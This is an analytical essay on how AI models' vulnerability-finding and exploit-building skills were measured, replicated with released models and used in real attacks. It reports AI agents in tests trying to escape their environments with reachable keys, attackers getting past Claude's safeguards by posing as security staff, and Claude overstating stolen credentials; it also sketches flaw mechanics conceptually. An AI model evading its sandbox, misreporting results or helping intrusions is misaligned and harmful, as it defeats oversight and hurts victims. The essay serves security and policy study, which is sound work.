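OpenAI has the better claim to having made a forecast. It said in November 2025 that a High model was near, and eleven weeks later it treated a model as High. But it gave no date and did not say how far the skill would go. It was also partly predicting the result of its own work, since it announced in December that it was investing in making its models better at defensive tasks such as auditing code, which involves looking for vulnerabilities.

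Anthropic wrote that it set up Project Glasswing because of capabilities it had "observed" in Mythos Preview. It therefore measured the skill in time to limit access, but this doesn't show that it predicted the skill. It called the model's hacking ability a result of "its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". This suggests the ability was a by-product of training the model to program well, though the statement doesn't rule out training on security tasks too. If hacking skill does mostly come with better programming, developers can't easily improve programming without also improving hacking, and should expect each new coding model to be better at both.

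The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, tried to put a speed on the trend. It estimated how quickly the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. Its first estimate was 8 months and its next was 4.7 months. Over a year, these imply growth by factors of

2^(12/8) = 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7) = 5.9

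By May 2026 the newest models were ahead of the faster trend as well, and Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges. Anyone who planned for 2026 using the 8-month doubling time would have expected less than half the growth that the revised figure implied, and actual growth was higher still. A doubling time is calculated from past models, so forecasts based on it will be too low if new models improve faster than those did.

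### What outsiders can still check

One obstacle for outsiders who want to test a developer's claims is that many of the fixed tests have become too easy. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 warned that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturated within months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, called public cyber benchmarks "useless". He said his company's agents had surpassed every one of them within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human experts.

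Slater sells automated attack testing, and his verdict is too sweeping. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and GPT-5.5 later solved only 58% of the flaws in SEC-bench Pro. But saturation does make models harder to rate. A low score can help a developer argue that a model is below a threshold, but a near-perfect score on an easy test doesn't show whether the model has reached it. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High because it could not rule that level out.

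Harder tests take more work to build, and the models' behavior makes the results harder to interpret. Slater described agents trying to break out of their test environment using keys they could reach on the machine. Testers then have to work out whether a model succeeded through the skill under test or an accidental shortcut, as OpenAI had to when its model found the key in the log.

The second obstacle is that outsiders often can't use the full model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and to withhold some details from riskier answers. It also monitors use and sends some high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which it considers less capable, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI's list of high-risk activities includes vulnerability research by agents, which is what most of the outside researchers in these cases were doing. Someone who repeated such an experiment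 without approval might get some refusals and some answers from GPT-5.2, so the results would not measure GPT-5.3-Codex alone.

Researchers can apply for fuller access. OpenAI asks people who often use the riskier capabilities to verify their identity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In August, Anthropic offered the successor to Mythos Preview to more defenders (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). On 6 October it expanded its verification programme to three tiers, which give qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer automatic blocks.

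These programmes let some outsiders test the stronger versions, but the developer decides who qualifies. Anyone else who gets a poor result from a public model learns little about what the unrestricted model can do. Maintainers such as pancake can still confirm the flaws a developer sends them. But they would need access to the model and the scaffold, or the developer's full records, to measure how many flaws the model misses, how many false reports the scaffold discards or what each real find costs.

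## Could models already on sale do what Mythos Preview did?

Few outsiders could use Mythos Preview after Anthropic withheld it in April 2026. But Anthropic had described some of the flaws the model found, and maintainers had patched them, so anyone could retrieve the unpatched code and give it to a model already on sale. Over the next two months, several companies and at least one hobbyist did so.

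Outside researchers' results range from every model finding a flaw to none finding it, mostly because the testers gave the models different amounts of help. Some gave the model one function, others named a file, and one company scanned a whole operating-system kernel. None of them got a released model to build and run a working exploit.

### Recognising a flaw in a chosen function

AISLE, which had found an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did, runs a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities with whichever models suit the job. It therefore benefits if people believe the system matters more than the model. By 9 April, two days after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort had published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on two of Anthropic's examples.

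One was a 17-year-old flaw in the part of the FreeBSD operating system that shares files over a network. A function there rebuilds part of an incoming message in a 128-byte buffer. It writes 32 bytes of its own, which leaves 96, and then copies in a credential from the sender without checking that it fits. Other code limits the credential to 400 bytes, so the copy can overrun the buffer by as much as

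400 - 96 = 304 bytes

Fort gave each model this function and told it that the function handles data from the network and that the sender controls the credential's length. The models had no tools and could reply only once. All eight found the overflow and rated its severity high or critical, including GPT-OSS-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The other flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, in code that keeps a list of gaps in the data a connection has delivered. The numbers that mark positions in the data wrap round to zero when they get too large, and comparing two numbers about two billion apart can give the wrong answer. OpenBSD never checked whether one of these numbers was too low. An attacker could choose a value that passed two comparisons that should never both be true, so that the code emptied the list and then tried to attach something to the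 last entry, which no longer existed.

GPT-OSS-120b explained the OpenBSD flaw fully and proposed essentially the fix that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 explained most of it, and the other six models missed essential steps. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios". Fort graded the answers himself and acknowledged that his prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to think about numbers wrapping round.

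Fort also used a short program that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but isn't. It puts a visitor's input in a list, shuffles the list and takes out a harmless constant instead, so the input never reaches the database. He tried more than 25 models on it, some of them in May 2025. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 got it right. The larger GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all the GPT-4.1 models reported a flaw. Fort saw something "close to inverse scaling", with small models beating large ones. A single sample is weak evidence for that, especially since he thought it was almost certainly in the large models' training data.

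#### The fixed version

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on the old code and three times on the repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The usual argument was that the credential's length could be negative, but the code defines the length as a number that can't be.

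A model that calls everything vulnerable would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the old code. The perfect detection score therefore means little for the three models that raised a false alarm every time. It means more for GPT-OSS-120b, which was right in all six of its runs. (A repaired function is an unusually hard case, since it looks almost exactly like the flawed one, so these models would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary code.)

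At least one model that anyone could download recognised both flaws when given the right function, and it could tell the flawed FreeBSD code from the repaired version. Mythos Preview was therefore not the only model that could recognise these flaws.

### Finding the needle

Many readers took Fort's result to mean more than that. *The Decoder* covered it under a headline that began "The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles". According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, sceptics including Bruce Schneier, Gary Marcus and Cal Newport cited the result.

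The main objection is that Fort had done the searching. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared looking for a needle in a haystack with looking for a "needle with two pieces of straw". The FreeBSD kernel has about 7.5 million lines of code, and the function in question takes up 58 of them. Whoever picks out those lines has already ruled out everything except

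58 / 7,500,000 = about 1 part in 130,000

And recognising the flaw still leaves the exploit to build, which was the more startling part of Anthropic's claim.

Fort had written much the same in his original post. He called his tests "narrower probes" and said the scores were an upper bound on what the models would do if they had to search for themselves. But he argued that a good scaffold gives the model small pieces of code anyway, and that Anthropic's scaffold does this. Anthropic has the model rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain flaws, then runs many copies that each start from a different file.

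That is a fair description of the method, but the objection still stands. A scaffold that splits a kernel into pieces gives the model every piece, and nearly all of them are free of vulnerabilities. The model must avoid reporting vulnerabilities in those pieces, and most of Fort's models failed a test of that ability.

### When the tester names only the file

Vidoc Security, which sells a code-scanning product, gave two leading released models more to do. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in opencode, a free coding agent. Vidoc chose the file that contained the flaw, and the model planned how to divide it into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could read any other file in the project. The plan divided the FreeBSD file into 42 chunks, and the flaw was in the thirtieth.

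Vidoc made three runs per model on five of Anthropic's examples:

| Program | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan (encryption library) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial | Partial |

Both models worked out the Botan flaw, which is an error in checking identity rather than a memory error. The library trusted a certificate, the document that proves a website's identity, if its name and key label matched those of a trusted one, without checking that it was the same certificate.

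"Partial" means the model did not reproduce the flaw. In the closest run on wolfSSL, the model found the right function but noticed a different missing check, one with a less serious consequence. A maintainer who received that report might have fixed the wrong flaw.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a simpler test. The company gave five released models the whole OpenBSD file and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts, and none produced a completely correct answer. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function every time but making it the main finding only once.

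Opus 4.6, which was in both tests, found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs but gave no fully correct answer in Semgrep's eight. The two companies may have graded differently, but the obvious explanation for the gap is Vidoc's chunking, which made the model look closely at every part of the file. Vidoc did not say how many false reports its many agents produced along the way.

The price in dollars is easier to estimate. Vidoc spent less than $30 per file. The FreeBSD kernel has roughly 35,000 files, so scanning all of them in this way would cost at most about

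35,000 × $30 = $1,050,000

The true figure would be much lower because most files are shorter than the ones Vidoc chose, and ranking the files first would reduce it further. But a good result on one file doesn't mean that anyone could afford to search a whole kernel the same way.

### Will It Mythos?

A hobbyist who doubted Anthropic's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview built a small benchmark to check them. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), published on the blog *I've done some things*, uses nine flaws from Anthropic's public list of Mythos finds. The hobbyist gave the model being tested each program as it was before the repair and told it which file to examine, but not what to look for. The model could also read the rest of the code. The hobbyist argued that naming the file was not a hint, because auditors normally go through a project file by file. But an auditor of a whole project would also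 have to sort through reports on all the other files.

GPT-5.5, Xiaomi's MiMo and a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 each found four of the nine flaws, with no false reports. Gemma got extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing, and it found one of its four flaws in those attempts. GPT-5.5 Pro found two of four before it used up its $100 budget. All the models did worse than the author had expected, and the author thought afterwards that Anthropic's claims might have some merit.

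These scores are very rough because they come from one run per flaw. Four successes out of nine are compatible with a true success rate between about 14% and 79%. The models also had internet access and could have looked up the published flaws, though the author saw no sign that they did.

The choice of cases matters more than the noise. Every flaw is on the list because Mythos Preview found it, so Mythos would automatically score nine out of nine, and the list can't include any flaw that GPT-5.5 would have found but Mythos missed. The author also used Opus 4.7 to check that each flaw was recognisable, which removed any that Opus couldn't understand. The benchmark can show that released models find, in a single try, some of the flaws Mythos found, but not how much better Mythos is, because nobody ran Mythos under the same conditions and Anthropic's usual method involves many attempts.

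### A cheap model on a whole kernel

Fort answered the needle objection more fully by searching a whole codebase. His *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a free scanner that by default uses GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. For every file, the model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. In a second request, it looks for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence against it, and gives a final verdict. The scanner never runs the program.

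He tested it first on the complete FreeBSD file, in its flawed and repaired versions. Three of the models had also been in his earlier test, so their results show what the extra steps changed:

| Set-up | Reported the flaw in the old code | Did not report it in the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| One function, one reply | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Whole file, with repeated review | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The review removed most of the false alarms but also some correct reports, which is usually worthwhile when there are thousands of files to check. However, Fort counted only reports of this flaw, so a run on the repaired file passed even if the scanner reported a different flaw that wasn't there.

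Fort then scanned all 35,000 files of the kernel in ten hours. The scan and his other experiments that weekend cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the scanner reviewed its own findings. Fort examined the 30 to 40 highest-confidence ones with the help of coding assistants and found that "a number" were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for network file sharing confirmed one bug, in the same component as Anthropic's example. The scanner also found a memory error about 26 years old, which FreeBSD's security team was still investigating when Fort wrote.

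So a very cheap released model could search millions of lines and find unknown bugs, with an expert reading a manageable number of reports at the end. This answers the objection better than the snippet tests did, but the scan couldn't have found Anthropic's example, because FreeBSD had already repaired it. Fort argued that the scanner treats each file separately, so it would have flagged the flaw in a full scan just as it did in the test. He did not test whether that report would have ranked among the top 30 or 40 of several hundred, the only ones anyone would have read.

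AISLE also tried the scanner on 15 other real flaws, which its full system had found in OpenSSL, and the scanner reliably detected only a handful. Fort expected the scanner to miss most of them, along with many of the more complicated flaws AISLE had found.

#### The June scoreboard

In June, Fort claimed in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's full system matched Mythos Preview at finding zero-days and sometimes beat it. His evidence was a count of credits in public security notices. For FreeBSD, he counted three CVEs each for AISLE and Anthropic, though AISLE found its three after FreeBSD had patched Anthropic's main example. For OpenSSL's April release, he counted five for AISLE and one for Anthropic. AISLE concluded that defenders don't need expensive models.

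Fort also cited the Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, which tracks CVEs credited to AI agents. By his account, it ranked AISLE first in three of its eight categories, including the total number of confirmed vulnerabilities, and Anthropic first in one. In a later forum comment, Fort wrote that AISLE outranked Anthropic in four of the eight.

Even if Fort's ranking is accurate, it compares two organisations' published output. AISLE had been working since mid-2025 with its own security experts, and Fort did not say which models had found which flaws or what the searches cost. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched months later, and a count of public notices leaves out anything the maintainers haven't announced. The FreeBSD result is the most useful part because it shows that a system built on widely available models could find serious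 flaws in code where Anthropic had already been looking. The count can't show whether the same system would have found Anthropic's flaws.

### Mythos Preview on curl

The Mythos scan of curl comes closest to testing whether Mythos can find vulnerabilities that other AI tools miss, because other tools, including AISLE's, had already checked the code. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but Daniel Stenberg's team accepted only one, which was of low severity.

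Stenberg explained on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that he had signed up for access to the model but never received it. Someone with access ran the scan of 178,000 lines of code in May and sent him the report. The label "confirmed" came from the AI. The three false positives concerned behaviour that curl's documentation already warns about. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools, though he added that this was only one program.

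Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the earlier tools had already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview was able to find. But in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg announced that curl's October release would fix 22 more, one serious enough to bring the release forward by several weeks. By November, his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Some of the later ones may be in code written after May, but most very probably aren't, so the Mythos scan must have missed many.

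The set-up probably explains some of this. According to the scan's notes, copies of the model read files, then a second reading checked each suspected flaw. The notes don't mention any test runs of curl, although Anthropic's usual scaffold includes them. Stenberg also didn't know how much computing the scan had used. The curl case is therefore good evidence that one pass with Mythos Preview doesn't find every flaw in a program, but much weaker evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

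Anthropic later scanned curl with its own scaffold, through the free service it opened to open-source projects in the autumn. It doesn't appear to say which model the service uses. As Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived on 5 November, and his team sorted them as follows:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity (11%).
- 36 were real but ordinary bugs (80%).
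- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 was backwards, and its proposed repair would have created the very flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but the scanner far too often labeled problems as vulnerabilities. The team had also recently adopted a stricter definition of a vulnerability, which made the 11% somewhat lower than it would otherwise have been.

### Was the flood of new flaws due to the model?

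Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a broader sign that Mythos Preview was better at searching for vulnerabilities. It counted the high-severity and critical CVEs of 21 large organisations. In April 2026 the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above.

The timing fits, but Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model. A company that suddenly spends far more on searching will find more flaws even with an unchanged model. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the spending would require testing Mythos Preview and an older model on the same code with the same budget. Epoch knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to distinguish the best models. It concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came mostly from raising fewer false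 alarms and judging severity better.

That seems right, although the maintainers' severity ratings and the November curl reports cast doubt on the part about severity. Released models could search large programs and find serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed. With enough attempts and a good scaffold, they could probably have found many of the flaws it found, but nobody has shown that they could have found most of them, or found them as cheaply. Fewer false alarms would also save people a lot of work.

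### Building exploits

The replications provide very little evidence about whether the models could build exploits. Fort told his models which protections were missing and asked how somebody might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. All seven whose answers he graded gave a plausible plan. He then gave them a problem that Mythos Preview had faced. Its attack needed over 1,000 bytes, but the overflow had room for 304, so Mythos Preview spread the attack over 15 requests. None of the other models proposed that. Some proposed ways to manage with less space, but Fort never ran any of them, and Vidoc didn't attempt an exploit. Fort thought building exploits was where Mythos Preview really stood out, and in June he said explicitly that he was not claiming AISLE could match it.

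#### Seven months ahead

Epoch tried to measure the gap by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. It plotted each model's score against time and drew a straight line through the results since early 2025. A model's lead is how long the line would take to reach that model's score.

| Model | Months ahead of trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
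| Mythos Preview (April version) | 7 | 3 to 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 5 |

The intervals overlap, so the size of the difference between the two models is uncertain. Some of the scores come from the developers' own tests, including one by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview exploited every flawed smart contract (a program that controls cryptocurrency) it was given. But several outside benchmarks found a difference in the same direction, and two of those with the largest gaps, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, were new and hard enough that the best models were not yet close to the maximum score.

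Many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch found that this was partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was considerably stronger. Several older benchmarks also couldn't show a difference because both models already scored near the maximum.

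#### The 32-step network

The two versions also explain most of the confusion over the best-known independent test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts inside the network without passwords and must complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

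In AISI's first comparison, GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The two models also scored similarly on AISI's hardest short tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of them and Mythos Preview 68.6%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7.

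AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. Its own later account, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gives these figures:

| Model | First report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (earlier version) | 6 of 10 (newer version) |

AISI's most recent figure for GPT-5.5 is three, up from two. AISI doesn't explain the change, which is too small to matter.

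Even the gap between six and three could easily be luck. If both models had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap at least that wide would appear in about one in four such comparisons. The second range, "Cooling Tower", adds some support for a real difference, since the newer Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and no other model had completed it. Neither range had active defenders, so the results don't show what either model would do against a company that was watching its network.

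The clearest gap is still in Anthropic's own Firefox test, where Mythos Preview was far better at building exploits than the company's previous best model. Heelan had shown with QuickJS in January that released models could already write exploits for small programs. On harder targets, no model on sale in April 2026 came close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back. GPT-5.5 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

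## What followed from learning about these skills only after release?

In the four best-known cases, the researchers published between eight days and thirteen months after the model's release.

| Model | Release | Publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | April 2024 | About 13 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | November 2024 | About 8.5 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 36 days |
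| GPT-5 | August 2025 | August 2025 | 8 days |

The Illinois researchers very probably tested GPT-4 Turbo, in which case the first interval shrinks to about five months. The Gemini interval starts with Google's announcement, when few customers could use the model, and Google employees published the findings.

The intervals get steadily shorter across the four chosen cases, but they aren't a measured trend, because other choices would give different intervals. For example, Reworr and colleagues published GPT-5's results in live hacking contests three months after its release. If their paper replaced XBOW's post in the table, GPT-5's interval would be longer than o3's.

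Publication dates are also a poor guide to when somebody discovered a skill. Heelan found the Linux flaw within nine days of o3's release, so at least 27 of the 36 days between release and publication came after the discovery. Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw about a month before Google described it. XBOW already had a finished scaffold and a commercial reason to publish quickly. Anyone who collects such cases now will miss slow discoveries in recent models, because a model released in spring 2026 has not yet been out for 13 months.

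### What happened in the meantime

Most of what researchers documented in these intervals was harmless or useful. The Illinois team ran its April attacks on its own machines, XBOW had the website owners' permission, and maintainers had patched the SQLite and Linux flaws before the researchers published.

The earliest attack described below dates from September 2025, a month after XBOW's post. Attackers may have used the models earlier without the public knowing, since they rarely explain their methods, only the developer can search the logs of a closed model, and nobody can search the logs of a model that attackers run on their own computers.

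### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

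The human operators picked the targets. Claude mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. After a break-in, it collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw that let an outsider send requests through the victim's server. The operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

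Anthropic gave no CVE numbers and did not say whether the flaws were already known. The one in the example is a common type of web flaw and could have been a mistake in the victim's own website, which no public catalogue would list. The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools and did little advanced exploit development, so sophisticated zero-days seem unlikely. Anthropic documented a released model finding and exploiting weaknesses in live targets, which is more than the GPT-4 agent had managed on real websites in 2024, but it did not document a model finding a new flaw in widely used software.

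Claude also made the attackers' work harder by claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything, much as curl's maintainers had to check bogus reports.

Other attackers apparently got less out of vulnerability research at the time. The gains that Google Threat Intelligence Group listed for the last quarter of 2025 were in scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, February 2026 edition).

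### A zero-day in criminal hands

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password get past two-factor authentication, the second login check, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit on a large scale.

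The flaw was a logic error. A developer had added an exception to the second check that contradicted the rule the program was supposed to enforce. Fuzzers would not detect this, but a language model can compare what the code does with what the developer seems to have intended.

Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw. Its published evidence was mostly the style of the script, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity score. That is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

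Google did not name the model. A spokesperson ruled out Gemini and Mythos, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hackers used AI to build zero-day attack, Google researchers say*. The criminals had therefore most likely used another model that was on sale or free to download. The newspaper also reported that the tool's developer fixed the flaw before anyone could use it. Google said more cautiously that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

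The same Google report describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse catalogued flaws and check exploits for them. GPT-4 had done the same job in the Illinois experiment two years earlier. Google thought the work would have been impractical on APT45's scale without AI.

### From patch to attack in four days

In late August 2026, attackers exploited two newly published flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. One let an attacker skip the login and the other let them load code. Within a day of publication, researchers had used AI to build working exploits, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*. Four days after publication, an attacker who probably also used AI hit hundreds of organisations. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) adds that the attacker seems to have used a language model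 to develop and test the exploit and to choose targets.

Besides PaperCut, the other main example in Google's November report was exploit_agent, a system Google found on a server its operator had left exposed. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identifies what the patch fixed, writes an exploit and launches it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying it had never before seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop".

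"Discovery" here means rediscovering a flaw that the maintainers had just fixed. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* makes a broader claim, that this was the first attack in which an AI system found and exploited vulnerabilities with no human involved. Even the narrower claim is incomplete, because the published accounts don't establish that exploit_agent's exploits obtained the stolen victim data on the server. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, and a note in a configuration file described exploit_agent as a "pilot".

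Google's analysts think that models are especially useful to attackers for exploiting flaws that already have a patch. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* explains that the attacker can concentrate on the old and new code, the release notes and any published research, while a search for zero-days has to cover far more. This agrees with the Illinois result that GPT-4 did much better when given a description of the flaw. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, told reporters that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, not necessarily using new methods (Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*).

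The zero-day numbers are harder to interpret. According to NTN24, attackers used an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, but 22 in August. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and exploitation. But a monthly total doesn't show which attackers used a model. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group also warned that its zero-day figures may be incomplete and may change as investigators learn of past incidents. One month at 22 justifies little more than watching the next few months.

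### Did release give an early warning?

One view is that releasing these models worked out fairly well because thousands of people could probe them while their hacking skills were still weak, which gave developers and defenders time to adjust. OpenAI leaned this way in 2023 when it wrote that it expected to learn more about GPT-4 after release. Anthropic came closest to defending the practice in its espionage report, where it argued for continuing to release models that attackers can misuse this way because the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Anthropic's argument is more about usefulness than discovery, but both arguments depend on the assumption that defenders gain more from access than attackers do.

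The timing mostly supports this view. The Illinois team published its first hacking agent 19 months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. Google announced Big Sleep's SQLite flaw 18 months before it reported the criminals' zero-day. Anyone who read the research had more than a year's warning, though these gaps would shrink if earlier attacks were discovered.

Developers were slow to use what outside researchers had found. Four months after the April study, OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o still included none in which the model was given a description of a flaw. Google involved the Big Sleep team in assessing a new model about 20 months after announcing the SQLite find.

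Defenders did better in some places than in others. Curl's team was fixing flaws much faster by early 2026, but one older version of the Linux kernel went months without the fix for Heelan's flaw.

Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, has seen the same problem on a larger scale. By its own count, in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026), its Athena project has taken in more than 40,000 findings since June and produced more than 2,000 patches. Chainguard wrote that the hard part was responsibly telling everyone affected, never producing the fixes.

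Many of those findings concern flaws that the maintainers had already fixed in the newest version, sometimes years ago, without requesting a CVE number. Security scanners therefore don't flag the old versions, which organisations still run on a great many machines, where the flaws can be exploited. A tool like exploit_agent, which compares old code with new, is well suited to finding such flaws.

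The early-warning view would be much weaker if attackers had been using these skills before researchers published them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could check this, at least for their own closed models, by searching whatever logs they still have from 2023 to 2025. The view would also be weaker if attackers consistently learned more from each publication than defenders did. The PaperCut case suggests they might, because a year's notice that models can exploit published flaws is of little use to an organisation that takes more than four days to install a patch.

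### Could a developer undo the same mistake with a stronger model?

The opposing view is that developers did not know what they were releasing and avoided harm because the models were weak. Heelan contributed to this argument in January 2026 by criticizing the developers' tests. Reworr and colleagues recommended restricting the release of open-weight models, because nobody can control or recall a model's abilities once people have downloaded it. Chainguard backed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and agreed that models can already do more than the rest of the world is prepared for, though it put its own effort into getting fixes to users.

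OpenAI can be criticized for not knowing about these skills in GPT-4 and o3, since it reported no test of what outsiders later got those models to do. That criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic in the espionage campaign. In the post that announced its report, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The company was struck by how quickly attackers had used those abilities at scale. They had got past Claude's training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Anthropic would have learned little from another test before release, but better safeguards might have stopped or shortened the attack.

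The developer of a closed model can partly undo its release by cutting off users who misuse it. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts as it identified them, over about ten days, and improved its detection afterwards. The bans did not recover the data the group had already stolen.

Attackers can get back in with somebody else's account, however. Google's incident-response company, Mandiant, investigated several break-ins in 2026 in which the intruders used up the victim's paid access to models. Help Net Security reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. In one case, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) made millions of requests in about 24 hours before anyone cancelled the stolen credentials. Thieves also resell such access. It is much harder for a developer to withdraw a closed model only from criminals than to withdraw it from everyone.

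Developers can't withdraw access to a model from people who have already downloaded its weights. Exploit_agent was connected both to leading commercial models and to models running on local machines. If every company had cut off the operator's access, the local models would have kept working. Google did not say which models wrote the exploits, so it's unclear how much this would have mattered.

There is little evidence so far that open-weight models have caused the feared harm. None of the attacks that Anthropic and Google described is known to have depended on one, and in spring 2026 these models were still far behind on SEC-bench Pro. The groups behind the best-documented attacks may have preferred stronger models while they could get them. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that underground prices for access to Gemini, Claude and commercial coding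 tools more than doubled during the year, which suggests that criminals still value them.

Anthropic became more cautious about release as its models improved. In November 2025 it defended continuing to release models after spies had used Claude, but five months later it withheld Mythos Preview. This change seems right. Learning about these skills only after release was tolerable with GPT-4 and o3, because the flaws were either already public or needed an expert to recognise them, and no known attack followed before the researchers published. It would be reckless with a model that can turn browser flaws into hundreds of working exploits.

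A harder test of both views may come soon. According to an NPR report that KIOS ran in April, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, somebody will release a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview by about April 2027. By early November 2026, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. If they patch most of the rest before such a model appears, and users install the patches, the months of restricted access will have given defenders a real head start. If attacks using previously unknown flaws don't increase in the year or so after the model's release, the fear of irreversible release will look exaggerated, at least for models of that strength. If they do increase, and investigators trace them to the model, its developer won't be able to stop the attackers by banning their accounts,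 because they will be running downloaded copies.
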